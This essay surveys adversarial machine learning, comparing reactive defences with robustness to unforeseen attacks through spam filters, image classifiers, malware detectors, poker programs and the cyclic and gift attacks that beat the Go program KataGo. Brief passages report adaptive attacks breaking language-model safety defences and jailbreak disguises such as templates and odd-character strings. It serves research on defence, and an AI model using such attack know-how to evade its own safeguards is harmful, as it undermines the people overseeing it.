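# Robustness to Unknown Adversaries and Reactive Defence Against Known Attacks

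## What separates reactive defence from robustness to unknown adversaries?

A reactive defence is one that its owner changes only in response to observed attacks. An email provider notices that messages containing the word "Viagra" are nearly always spam, so it blocks them. Spammers switch to "vi@gra", and the provider blocks that as well. At each point the filter does well on the kinds of spam already seen. Robustness to unknown adversaries is the ability to do well on future spam, including spam that uses methods nobody had in mind when building the filter. Engineers face the choice between reactive defence and robustness in any system that people deliberately try to beat, including malware scanners, face recognition, ciphers and the safety training of chatbots.

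Spam filtering also provides an early measurement of how well reactive defence can work. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both kinds give every word a weight, add up the weights in a message and block it if the total is too high. Lowd and Meek then padded spam with words typical of ordinary correspondence. An attacker with no access to the filter needed 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam through, and one who could send test messages needed about 30. In a simulated campaign, the amount of spam the filters caught fell by between 63% and 99.9%, depending on the filter and the word list. Retraining on the padded messages restored both filters to about their original performance.

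Reactive defence therefore worked against an attack that the filters had already seen. Lowd and Meek call frequent retraining the only remedy they know of, and they say they are assuming and hoping that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Describing the attacker

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A spammer, for example, wants to reach the inbox, might know which words are common in ordinary English, and can rewrite anything as long as the advertisement stays readable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, because nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. A strong enough attacker can always win, for instance by flipping bits in the model's weights.

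*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard notation for the "can do" part, a function T: X → 2^X called the attack space. Here X is the set of possible inputs and 2^X is the set of all subsets of X. For each input x, T(x) is the set of all altered versions of x that the attacker may submit. A common choice for images is T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5}, the set of pictures whose pixel values lie within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the original's.

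An attack method searches T(x) for a version of the input that the model gets wrong. A perfect search would always find the version with the highest error, but this is infeasible, so attackers use approximations such as projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly adjusts the input slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, and moves it back into T(x) whenever it leaves.

Robustness is performance against the worst attack in the space. For a model M it means keeping this quantity small:

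E [ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer for x, ℓ is a penalty for getting it wrong, and E is the average over inputs. Testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they estimate it by attacking the model, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. A static evaluation runs only a fixed list of existing attacks. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs for the particular defence and keeps revising until it works or they give up. Carlini and colleagues think static tests are of very little use, because researchers tuned all the existing attacks against older defences. One of their examples is gradient masking, in which the defence distorts the gradients that projected gradient descent relies on, so the usual attacks fail. An attacker who knows this can reconstruct a usable gradient by querying the model, or switch to a different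 loss function, and find the harmful inputs that were in T(x) all along.

Many defences for image classifiers rely on adversarial training. The developer must choose a set of attacks, T, in advance, then repeatedly generate attacks from T against the model as it trains, and train it to classify the attacked images correctly.

Security designers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret. This assumption goes back to August Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. In the translation that Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), the second rule requires a system that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", which means its security must depend entirely on the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

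Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn anew for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

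Kerckhoffs's principle specifies what the attacker knows, but not what the attacker can do. A classifier might withstand an attacker who has all of its code and weights but makes only the small pixel changes the developer planned for, and still fail against one with no inside knowledge who shifts the colours.

### One attack, several attacks, unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The defender, who knows T, chooses a way of building a model. The attacker, who may know how the defender builds models, chooses a search procedure. The defender then trains and deploys the model, and the attacker sends it altered inputs. The defender wins if the model's error stays below one threshold on those inputs and below another on ordinary inputs. The second threshold rules out useless defences, such as a spam filter that blocks all email.

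In the version that most research has studied, the attacker and defender share a single attack space T. A second version gives both of them the same list of several attack spaces, such as small changes to many pixels and larger changes to a few. This is harder for the defender, but the defender still knows everything on the list. Attacks are unforeseen only when the attacker's list includes attacks beyond those on the defender's list. Formally, for at least some input x, the union of the defender's attack spaces is a strict subset of the union of the attacker's.

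On this definition, whether an attack is "unforeseen" depends on the defence. An old, well-documented attack can still be unforeseen for a model whose developers did not account for it. Defending against ten known attacks instead of one therefore leaves the defender no better prepared for attacks outside those ten.

The scoring method also matters. Averaging error over a list of attacks makes a model that resists nine and fails on the tenth look more robust than it is, because a real attacker would use the tenth. Dai and colleagues also describe a harsher score, in which the attacker may apply several alterations to one input in sequence. A spammer can misspell words and add padding in the same message, and a defender who has tested against each trick separately may not have tested against both together.

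### How new is a new attack?

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a known method, such as a "vi@gra" message from an unfamiliar address. A filter trained on thousands of such messages should catch it through ordinary machine learning.

A new variant of an attack changes the method but stays inside the threat model. The spammer invents another spelling, or pads with words from a different newspaper. With images, a researcher might find a better way to search the same T. A filter that blocks spellings one at a time will miss the new spelling, but a defence that is robust over all of T will not, because the worst case over T already includes it.

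Other methods fall outside the threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers in 2005 began putting their message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Providers responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software to extract text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out spam bots, and defenders switched to classifiers based on low-level visual features.

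Whether an attack counts as a variant or an outside method depends on how the defender drew the threat model. Padding is outside a threat model that covers only misspelling suspicious words, but it is a variant if the model covers any change to the words, which leaves only the picture trick outside. So a defender can make future attacks less novel by widening T, but Biggio and Roli note that defences that more tightly enclose the legitimate inputs they were trained on may also misclassify more legitimate inputs.

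Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated threat model does not count as breaking a defence. If the developers promised robustness to changes of size 1.5 on one measure of distance, an attack that is small on another measure does not refute their claim. This is a sensible rule for judging papers, but Carlini and colleagues add that such an attack can still show that the system has limited use in practice. If an attack gets unwanted pictures past a filter, users still receive them, whatever threat model the developers stated.

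Unknown methods are also different from unknown goals. In the formula for robustness, the methods are in T and the goal is in the penalty ℓ, which defines what counts as harm. A defender can get one right and the other wrong. Biggio and Roli describe an attack by Blaine Nelson and colleagues on spam filters that learn from incoming mail. The attacker sends spam full of innocent words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate email. The method is close to the padding that Lowd and Meek studied, but the goal is to block legitimate email, and a defender who counts only the spam that gets through would miss the damage. The attack also works through retraining, which is what protected the filters against padding.

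### Two arms races

The idea of reactive and proactive "arms races" in machine-learning security comes largely from a group at the University of Cagliari in Italy. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) describes each as a cycle. In the reactive arms race, the attacker studies the defence and finds a way past it, the designer studies the attack and updates the classifier, usually by retraining it or adding new features, and the attacker starts again. In the proactive one, before releasing the classifier, the designer models the attacker, simulates attacks, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where they seem worthwhile, and repeats the process.

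Biggio and colleagues expect the proactive cycle to delay each step of the reactive race, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find a weakness, but they do not claim that it ends the race.

A proactive defence can still fail against unknown attacks, because its designer can only simulate attacks they have thought of. Imagine a provider in 2004 that tested its spam filter against every misspelling and padding scheme it could think of before switching it on. That provider would have been proactive, since it prepared for attacks it had guessed instead of ones it had observed, but image spam would still have passed through the filter a year later. Biggio and Roli concede this about their own approach. Borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's phrase, they write that modelling attacks relies on "known unknowns", while the real threat in many security problems comes from unknown unknowns, which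 proactive design can mitigate but not predict.

A defender can also guess wrong about what the attacker knows. Lowd and Meek discuss a spam filter that Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004, which adjusts in advance for the spammer's best move. The design assumes that the spammer has complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but is unaware of the adjustment. Kerckhoffs's principle rules out that last assumption.

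A defence built in reaction to an attack can also be broad. Fingerprinting known spam pictures and extracting text from any picture were both reactions to image spam. Text extraction was the broader defence because it also works on new pictures, provided the lettering is legible, while fingerprints match only pictures that somebody has already reported. Spammers got round both with noise.

Reactive defences also differ in how much of the past they use. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) criticises reactive approaches for not anticipating the next generation of vulnerabilities, but a footnote cites reactive methods that can compete with proactive ones in certain abstract models. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) studies such a method. It models a company's network as a graph in which each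 edge is a step an intruder can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the edges. It starts without knowing the intruder's methods or goals, since it discovers an edge only when an attack uses it and never needs to know what the intruder gains at each point.

Barth and colleagues' reactive defender keeps a running tally of attacks on each edge and gradually shifts its budget towards the edges with high tallies. A cruder defender would move the whole budget to wherever the last attack came through. Suppose there are two edges, A and B, equally hard to defend, and each attack on an edge doubles its weight. After three attacks through A and then one through B, the weights are 8 and 2, so A gets 80% of the budget and B gets 20%. The cruder defender would now spend everything on B, even though three of the four attacks came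 through A. Barth and colleagues agree that the cruder approach is probably ineffective, but argue that critics of reactive security wrongly assume all reactive defence works that way. Their own defender still has to suffer the first attack on each edge.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) compares robustness to a thicker vault around a precious object, and reactive defence to a better alarm. The vault raises the effort a thief needs. The alarm shortens the response window, the time between the first use of a new attack and the moment the defence stops it. This improves resilience, meaning how quickly and fully a system recovers after a successful attack. The paper supports using both, but shows that robustness can make reactive defence harder. A classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs is hard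 to evade, but an attacker who succeeds must imitate legitimate inputs so closely that the classifier's owner will struggle to notice the attack or retrain against it. A classifier that accepts a wider range of inputs is easier to evade but also easier to repair.

Sethi and colleagues propose hiding from the attacker which features of an input matter, so that a successful attack still leaves traces. This is in tension with Kerckhoffs's principle, which they themselves cite against relying too much on obscurity. Carlini and colleagues set two tests for a legitimate secret. Whether the hidden features pass would depend on whether an attacker can work them out by probing, and whether the owner can switch to others if that happens.

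## Why would a defence that stops every known attack fail against the next one?

The argument for preparing for unknown adversaries has four premises:

1. The attacker chooses a method after seeing the defence.
2. Known attacks are a small part of the attack space.
3. Success against known attacks does not carry over to the rest of the space.
4. The attacker does the harm before the defender can respond.

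An attacker who can see which methods a defence stops will pick another. If there are many others and the defence isn't particularly strong against them, the attacker will soon find one that works, and the defender will learn of it from the damage. This conclusion depends on all of these conditions. For example, a defender who can undo any damage within the hour has little to fear from a new attack, and a defender whose training carries over to new attacks doesn't need to predict them.

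Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is robust only if no attack in the threat model works. Stopping a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted general search methods to attack each of 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

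New attacks are also easy to create. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four against image classifiers, including artificial fog and snow in patterns that a program chooses to cause errors. Existing defences gave little protection against them.

### When an opponent picks the test cases

A filter trained on many attacks might also handle new ones, since machine-learning systems routinely handle inputs they have never seen. The standard guarantee for this comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution. If at least one rule in the family the learner chooses from makes no errors, a number of training examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough to get the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the family's VC dimension,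 the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

This guarantee allows errors as long as they are rare among ordinary inputs, but an attacker doesn't have to send ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it, which turns a 1% error rate into 100%. Random testing may not reveal the danger. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

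Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and has to learn the right cut-off for blocking. If the scores of ordinary messages are spread evenly, a few hundred labelled examples will usually place the cut-off within about 1% of the right spot. But an opponent who chooses the messages can send one that scores 0.5, then one that scores 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which side of 0.5 the right cut-off turns out to be, and keep halving the range. The earlier messages don't show which side of the cut-off the next one falls on, so in the worst case the filter gets every one wrong. The opponent can cause about 20 mistakes this way if there are a million possible scores, and an unlimited number if the score is continuous.

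The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner. It is infinite for cut-offs on a continuous scale, although their VC dimension is only 1.

Much of the difficulty of defending against an attacker seems to come from not knowing the attack space. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that a learner who knows the attack space, whatever it is, needs at most a constant factor more training examples than one who faces no attacker. Such a learner can look for rules that give the right answer on each training example and on every altered version of it the attacker might send. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method does this on many random subsets of the data and lets the resulting rules vote. The theorem doesn't cover computing time, and they note that adversarially trained networks often do much worse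 on new data than on their training data.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner who doesn't know the attack space but can consult a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and an input, the oracle either returns an altered version of the input that the model gets wrong or confirms that there is none. Even with this help, the learner is guaranteed to succeed only if the family of rules has a finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes the continuous cut-off. Programming the oracle would also require knowing the attack space already. Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner who has only a real attacker to learn from, and who must suffer a successful attack before each update to the model.

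Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the two sources of error. Let S be the attack space the defender trained on and T the larger one the attacker really has. For a model f, L̂_S(f) is the error on the training data under the worst attacks in S, L_S(f) is the same error averaged over all inputs, and L_T(f) is the average error under the worst attacks in T. Then:

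L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

More data reduces the second bracket, which is the ordinary gap between training and test data, but not the first, which is the error from having the wrong threat model. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal show that the first bracket is small if the model's internal features change little when the attacker alters the input in any way T allows. The defender can measure that change only over S, so the result helps when features that are stable under known attacks are also fairly stable under unknown ones. In their tests on image classifiers, training for stability over S did improve robustness to unforeseen attacks.

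### How far protection carries over

Whether protection carries over therefore depends on what the attacks have in common. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, using a detector that turns each program file into an image and is regularly retrained on newer malware. One of the two attacks they tested slightly changes every pixel of the image. The other, MalGuise, reroutes jumps in the program's code without changing what the program does. The table gives the share of malware that got past the detector.

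| Training | Pixel attack | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 13% |
| Trained on the pixel attack | 3% | 14% |
| Trained on MalGuise | 100% | 5% |

Training against either attack protected the detector well from that attack but gave it no protection from the other. The protection carried over only partly to a stronger version of the same attack, since pixel changes four times as large still fooled the pixel-trained detector 76% of the time. The 100% figures probably overstate the practical danger, because the pixel attack needs full access to the model and alters the image without producing a working program that matches it.

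The language-model defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives the opposite result. A version trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, without the templates or strings of odd characters that people use to disguise them, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. A version also trained on both kinds of disguise rejected 96.6%. A plausible reason is that a disguised request still contains a harmful one, so a defence that responds to the harm doesn't need to recognise the disguise. The two malware attacks share no such element at the level of pixels.

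Protection against known attacks often doesn't carry over to new ones, though sometimes it does. Go programs trained against one attack have lost to others, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to ask how any defence performs against people who design attacks specifically for it.

### A tuned defence and a general one

Suppose a company faces two possible attacks: A, which everyone knows, and B, which nobody has used yet. Its engineers can build a defence tuned to A, which fails against A 1% of the time and against B 90% of the time, or a general defence, which fails against either attack 20% of the time.

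If all attackers use A, the tuned defence is 20 times better than the general one, making it what game theorists call the best response to A. But an attacker who can choose freely will use B and win 90% of the time. The general defence is the minimax choice, meaning that the attacker's highest success rate against it (20%) is lower than against any other available defence. Switching between the two at random doesn't help against an attacker who can choose freely, because every 10% of the time that the company uses the tuned defence raises B's success rate by 7 percentage points.

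Now suppose attackers use A with probability p and B otherwise. The tuned defence loses this often:

0.01p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.89p

The tuned defence's loss rate is below 0.20 only when p is greater than 0.70/0.89, or about 0.79. The defence loses about 5% of the time at p = 0.95 and about 46% at p = 0.5.

The company can't safely estimate p from its records. Before anyone has used B, every recorded attack is A, so p looks like 1. Installing the tuned defence then gives attackers a reason to switch to B. The threshold also assumes that both attacks do the same harm. If a successful B does ten times as much damage as a successful A, the tuned defence is better only when p is above 0.97.

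One fix is to run both defences and block whatever either one flags. An attack would then have to get past both, so A would succeed at most 1% of the time and B at most 20%. Li and colleagues propose this for malware detectors. The company would need more computing and would get more false alarms, since each defence wrongly blocks some legitimate inputs that the other would let through.

### The same trade-off in poker

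*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured this trade-off in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. It scored programs in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale.

They first computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs. For each program, they typically watched 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and calculated the most profitable reply to those habits. The replies were very good against their targets. The one built for A60, a weak program, won 2,170 per hand against it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other seven opponents. Its average over the whole field was −142, even including the win over A60.

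The seven best responses averaged between −148 and 3. A program that played close to a Nash equilibrium averaged 56 and did not lose to any opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. But the near-equilibrium program did not model its opponents, and it won only 93 from A60.

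Best responses were sensitive even to small errors in the model. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 against S1239, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against it.

Johanson and colleagues' compromise is the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent behaves as the model predicts with probability p, and otherwise plays freely and as well as possible. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains, the free opponent also knows what the player believes. The player finds an equilibrium of this modified game. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and p = 1 gives the best response to the model. In the company's case, the solution switches from the general defence to the tuned one at p = 0.79, because there is no useful defence between them. In poker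 the change is gradual because there are a huge number of intermediate strategies.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy does better against the model than a restricted Nash response r unless its worst result is lower than r's. Let v be the player's result in equilibrium, and let v − ε be the worst result that r can suffer. The free opponent will inflict that result, so r scores p × (its winnings against the model) + (1 − p)(v − ε) in the modified game. Any other strategy whose worst result is no lower than v − ε gets at least v − ε against the free opponent. If it also won more against the model, it would beat r in the modified game, which is impossible because r is already the best reply there.

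For each of the seven targets, the researchers chose p so that the worst-case loss ε was about 100. The restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78 over the field, far better than the best responses. The response built for A60 still won 582 against A60. The response built for S1399 now won 105 against S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239 itself.

The averages for the restricted responses are slightly inflated because each includes the opponent the program was built to beat. With that opponent excluded, the A60 program averages about 7 against the others, while the near-equilibrium program averages about 51 against them. The near-equilibrium program scores higher in all seven such comparisons, though by less than 5 in three of them. A single restricted response is therefore still worse than minimax play against an opponent that nobody has modelled.

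Johanson and colleagues tested a learning algorithm against two programs that other people had developed independently. When the algorithm could choose among four restricted responses during each match, it won more from these programs than the near-equilibrium program did. It did poorly when it chose among four best responses instead. Adapting during a match therefore helped against unfamiliar opponents, provided that the available strategies were already fairly robust.

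A more recent version limits the worst-case loss directly. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe a player that calculates how much each new strategy could lose to a perfect opponent and rejects any strategy that exceeds a fixed budget. If the model of the opponent is wrong, the player wins less than predicted, but its expected loss stays within the budget. In a small poker game, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain against one opponent, with 6% of the best response's worst-case loss. Mixing equilibrium play with the best response could lose nearly 14 times as much as Li and Huang's method.

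Poker is an easier setting than security because the rules list every legal move, so Li and Huang's player can search the whole game for its worst case. A company can search only the attacks in its threat model, which might not include B.

### Many attackers are lazy

Attackers could choose their attack after seeing the defence, but many don't bother. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that attacks on the web involve only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. The attacks in common use are therefore a small part of the known ones, though known attacks may themselves be a small part of the attack space.

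One possible explanation is that a new exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers put off developing one while the old ones are still profitable. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec match its predictions. Mass attackers mostly use one vulnerability per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and are slow to adopt new ones.

Suppose each successful attack on the company earns the attacker $100. Against the tuned defence, A earns an average of $1 per attempt and B earns $90. If B costs $8,900 to develop, the extra $89 per attempt covers that cost after 100 attempts. An attacker with one target and a few attempts will therefore stay with A, while one attacking thousands of machines should switch to B.

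But a mass attacker cares about the average target, not this particular company. If most other firms are still vulnerable to A, attackers can keep profiting from it and don't need B, so the company can tune its defence to A and have a p close to 1. Once most firms have done the same, A is no longer profitable and attackers have a reason to develop B. Tuning therefore works best for a company that adapts faster than other firms, and it is unreliable for a defence that everybody uses.

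Some attackers do put effort into new attacks. Allodi and colleagues exclude groups that pick a few valuable targets and tailor their attacks to them. These groups carry out a small share of attacks, but a defender with something valuable to protect may care about them most. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards also update their methods quickly. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. The case for expecting attackers to reuse old attacks also depends on new ones staying expensive to develop.

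Even attackers who make little effort can fall outside a threat model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a study that sorted the tricks of spammers who post explicit pictures into seven types, such as covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. The spammers appear to reuse a fixed set of tricks, which helps a reactive defender. But the tricks are plainly visible, so a classifier built to withstand tiny pixel changes has no guarantee against any of them.

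### How quickly the defender has to respond

The 0.79 threshold also sets a deadline for retuning the defence. Suppose attackers switch to a new method every 100 days, and the company's engineers retune the defence each time. The defence fails against 90% of attacks before it is retuned and 1% afterwards. Overall, it beats the general defence as long as retuning takes less than about 21 of the 100 days. This assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate and that the retuned defence still stops the old methods.

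A spam filter under central control can probably meet that deadline, but software that runs on other people's machines often can't. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. In their model, the share of machines left unpatched falls exponentially. If that share reaches 10% after exactly six months, about three-quarters of machines are still unpatched after 21 days. At that rate, the tuned defence would be the better choice only if about a year passed between new attack methods.

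This way of counting treats one large loss as equal to many small ones, which is reasonable for spam. Barth and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a reactive defender can do about as well as the best fixed proactive one. But counting losses this way is not reasonable for a company that could be ruined by its first loss to B.

### No defence withstands everything

The four premises seem to count against the general defence too. A and B beat it 20% of the time, but some attack C may beat it 90% of the time, and an attacker who moves second will look for C.

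This objection is correct about defences that claim to stop everything. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no classifier can guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary inputs if it has to classify every one, because some inputs are too far from the training data for anyone to infer the right answer. For example, a system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans had no COVID-19 scans in its training data.

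Their solution is to let the classifier abstain. Given a batch of new inputs, their algorithm searches for a rule that agrees with the classifier on the training data but often disagrees with it on the batch. It then refuses to classify the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search. This guarantees few errors among the inputs it accepts and few refusals of ordinary inputs, even when the attacker knows the classifier. However, there is no fixed limit on how many unusual inputs it may refuse, and someone has to handle those. The algorithm also needs more data. Cutting the error bound tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples, compared with roughly ten times as many in ordinary PAC learning.

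One can reasonably defend a claim about a wider but still limited attack space. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's definition of robustness to unforeseen attacks reflects this by letting the permitted gap in performance depend on the attack space, T. The gap should be small for a reasonable T, such as changes that people can't see, and may be infinite when the attacker can do anything.

Widening the space can make a detector worse at catching ordinary malware. When Li and colleagues extended their MalGuise training to older malware as well as recent samples, the attack's success rate fell from 5% to 3%, but the share of ordinary malware that the detector caught fell from 70% to 31%, a loss few companies would accept. The benefit depends largely on how hard it is to find an attack outside the wider space. If C is as easy to develop as B was, the general defence protects the company for only a little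 longer. If C takes months of skilled work, most of the attackers that Allodi and colleagues describe will choose another target.

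## What happened when Go programs were trained against a known attack?

Researchers have used the board game Go to measure how hard it is to find an attack that gets past a defence. They trained an attacking program to beat a defender, trained the defender to resist it, and then trained new attackers.

Go looks like an easy game in which to build a robust defence. As in poker, every attack has to follow the rules. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they shouldn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, since perfect play would be both strong and robust.

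An earlier experiment had left open whether being good at a game protects a program from attack. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked programs that controlled simulated humanoids in two-player contests. In one contest a runner had to get past a blocker, and the researchers trained new blockers to beat one particular runner. These blockers won by collapsing on the ground in odd poses, which made the runner fall over. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note that retraining an attacked program protected it from the opponent it trained against but left it vulnerable to new ones. But the humanoids were worse at these contests than people would be, so they might have lost because they were weak players.

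### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

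KataGo, which David Wu created, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches by playing out promising sequences and running the network on the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it examines. With no search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

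In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. When an attacker searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack Wang and colleagues found exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games against the version with no search. They then added a rule to KataGo that forbade passing while a pass could still change the result. The pass attack lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When they ran the same training procedure against the patched program, it produced the cyclic attack.

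In a cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to surround. KataGo's stones eventually form a ring around this group. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as even an amateur would, but it usually fails to do so in time. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

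KataGo's superhuman strength did not make it robust. The cyclic attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

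In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested a possible cause. The network may estimate a group's safety by doing something like moving along it in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. Wu estimated that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, so ordinary training does little to push the network toward a better method.

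### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. Adding problem positions to the training is a normal way to improve KataGo. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes an online community that looks for positions KataGo misreads so that the program can train on them.

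The training worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a December 2023 version of KataGo that had received over three times as much of this special training. Training the cyclic attacker further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, according to their introduction. That figure is presumably for KataGo with limited search, because they report 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In one game at 65,536 visits, described on their website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had formed a loose ring around the inner group by move 98. It missed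 its last chance to escape at move 210 and lost the whole ring at move 217.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings by training another attacker from an early copy that had not yet learned the cyclic method. It learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, even though KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

The gift attack uses the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason, which a human would not do. It then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids this, so a group of the attacker's that should have died gets a second eye and survives. In one game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, then revived one of the attacker's dead groups at move 344 and another around move 366,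 and lost.

Wu found that older versions of KataGo also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness probably predates the training on rings. It is also shallower than the cyclic weakness. The attacker's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, because the damage is only a few moves away and a longer search finds it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of its 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May version. The retrained attacker builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

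This retraining took 293 GPU-days, meaning 293 days on a single V100 graphics chip or about ten days on 30 of them. Pelrine then copied the large-ring method by hand and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps KataGo had trained against too few attacks. If the number of effective attacks is limited, a program that keeps training against new ones should eventually have no weaknesses left. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. During its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and 82% against itself, to preserve its general strength.

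Each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, as long as it had a moderate amount of search. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. In a static evaluation, these results would make the final defender look very robust.

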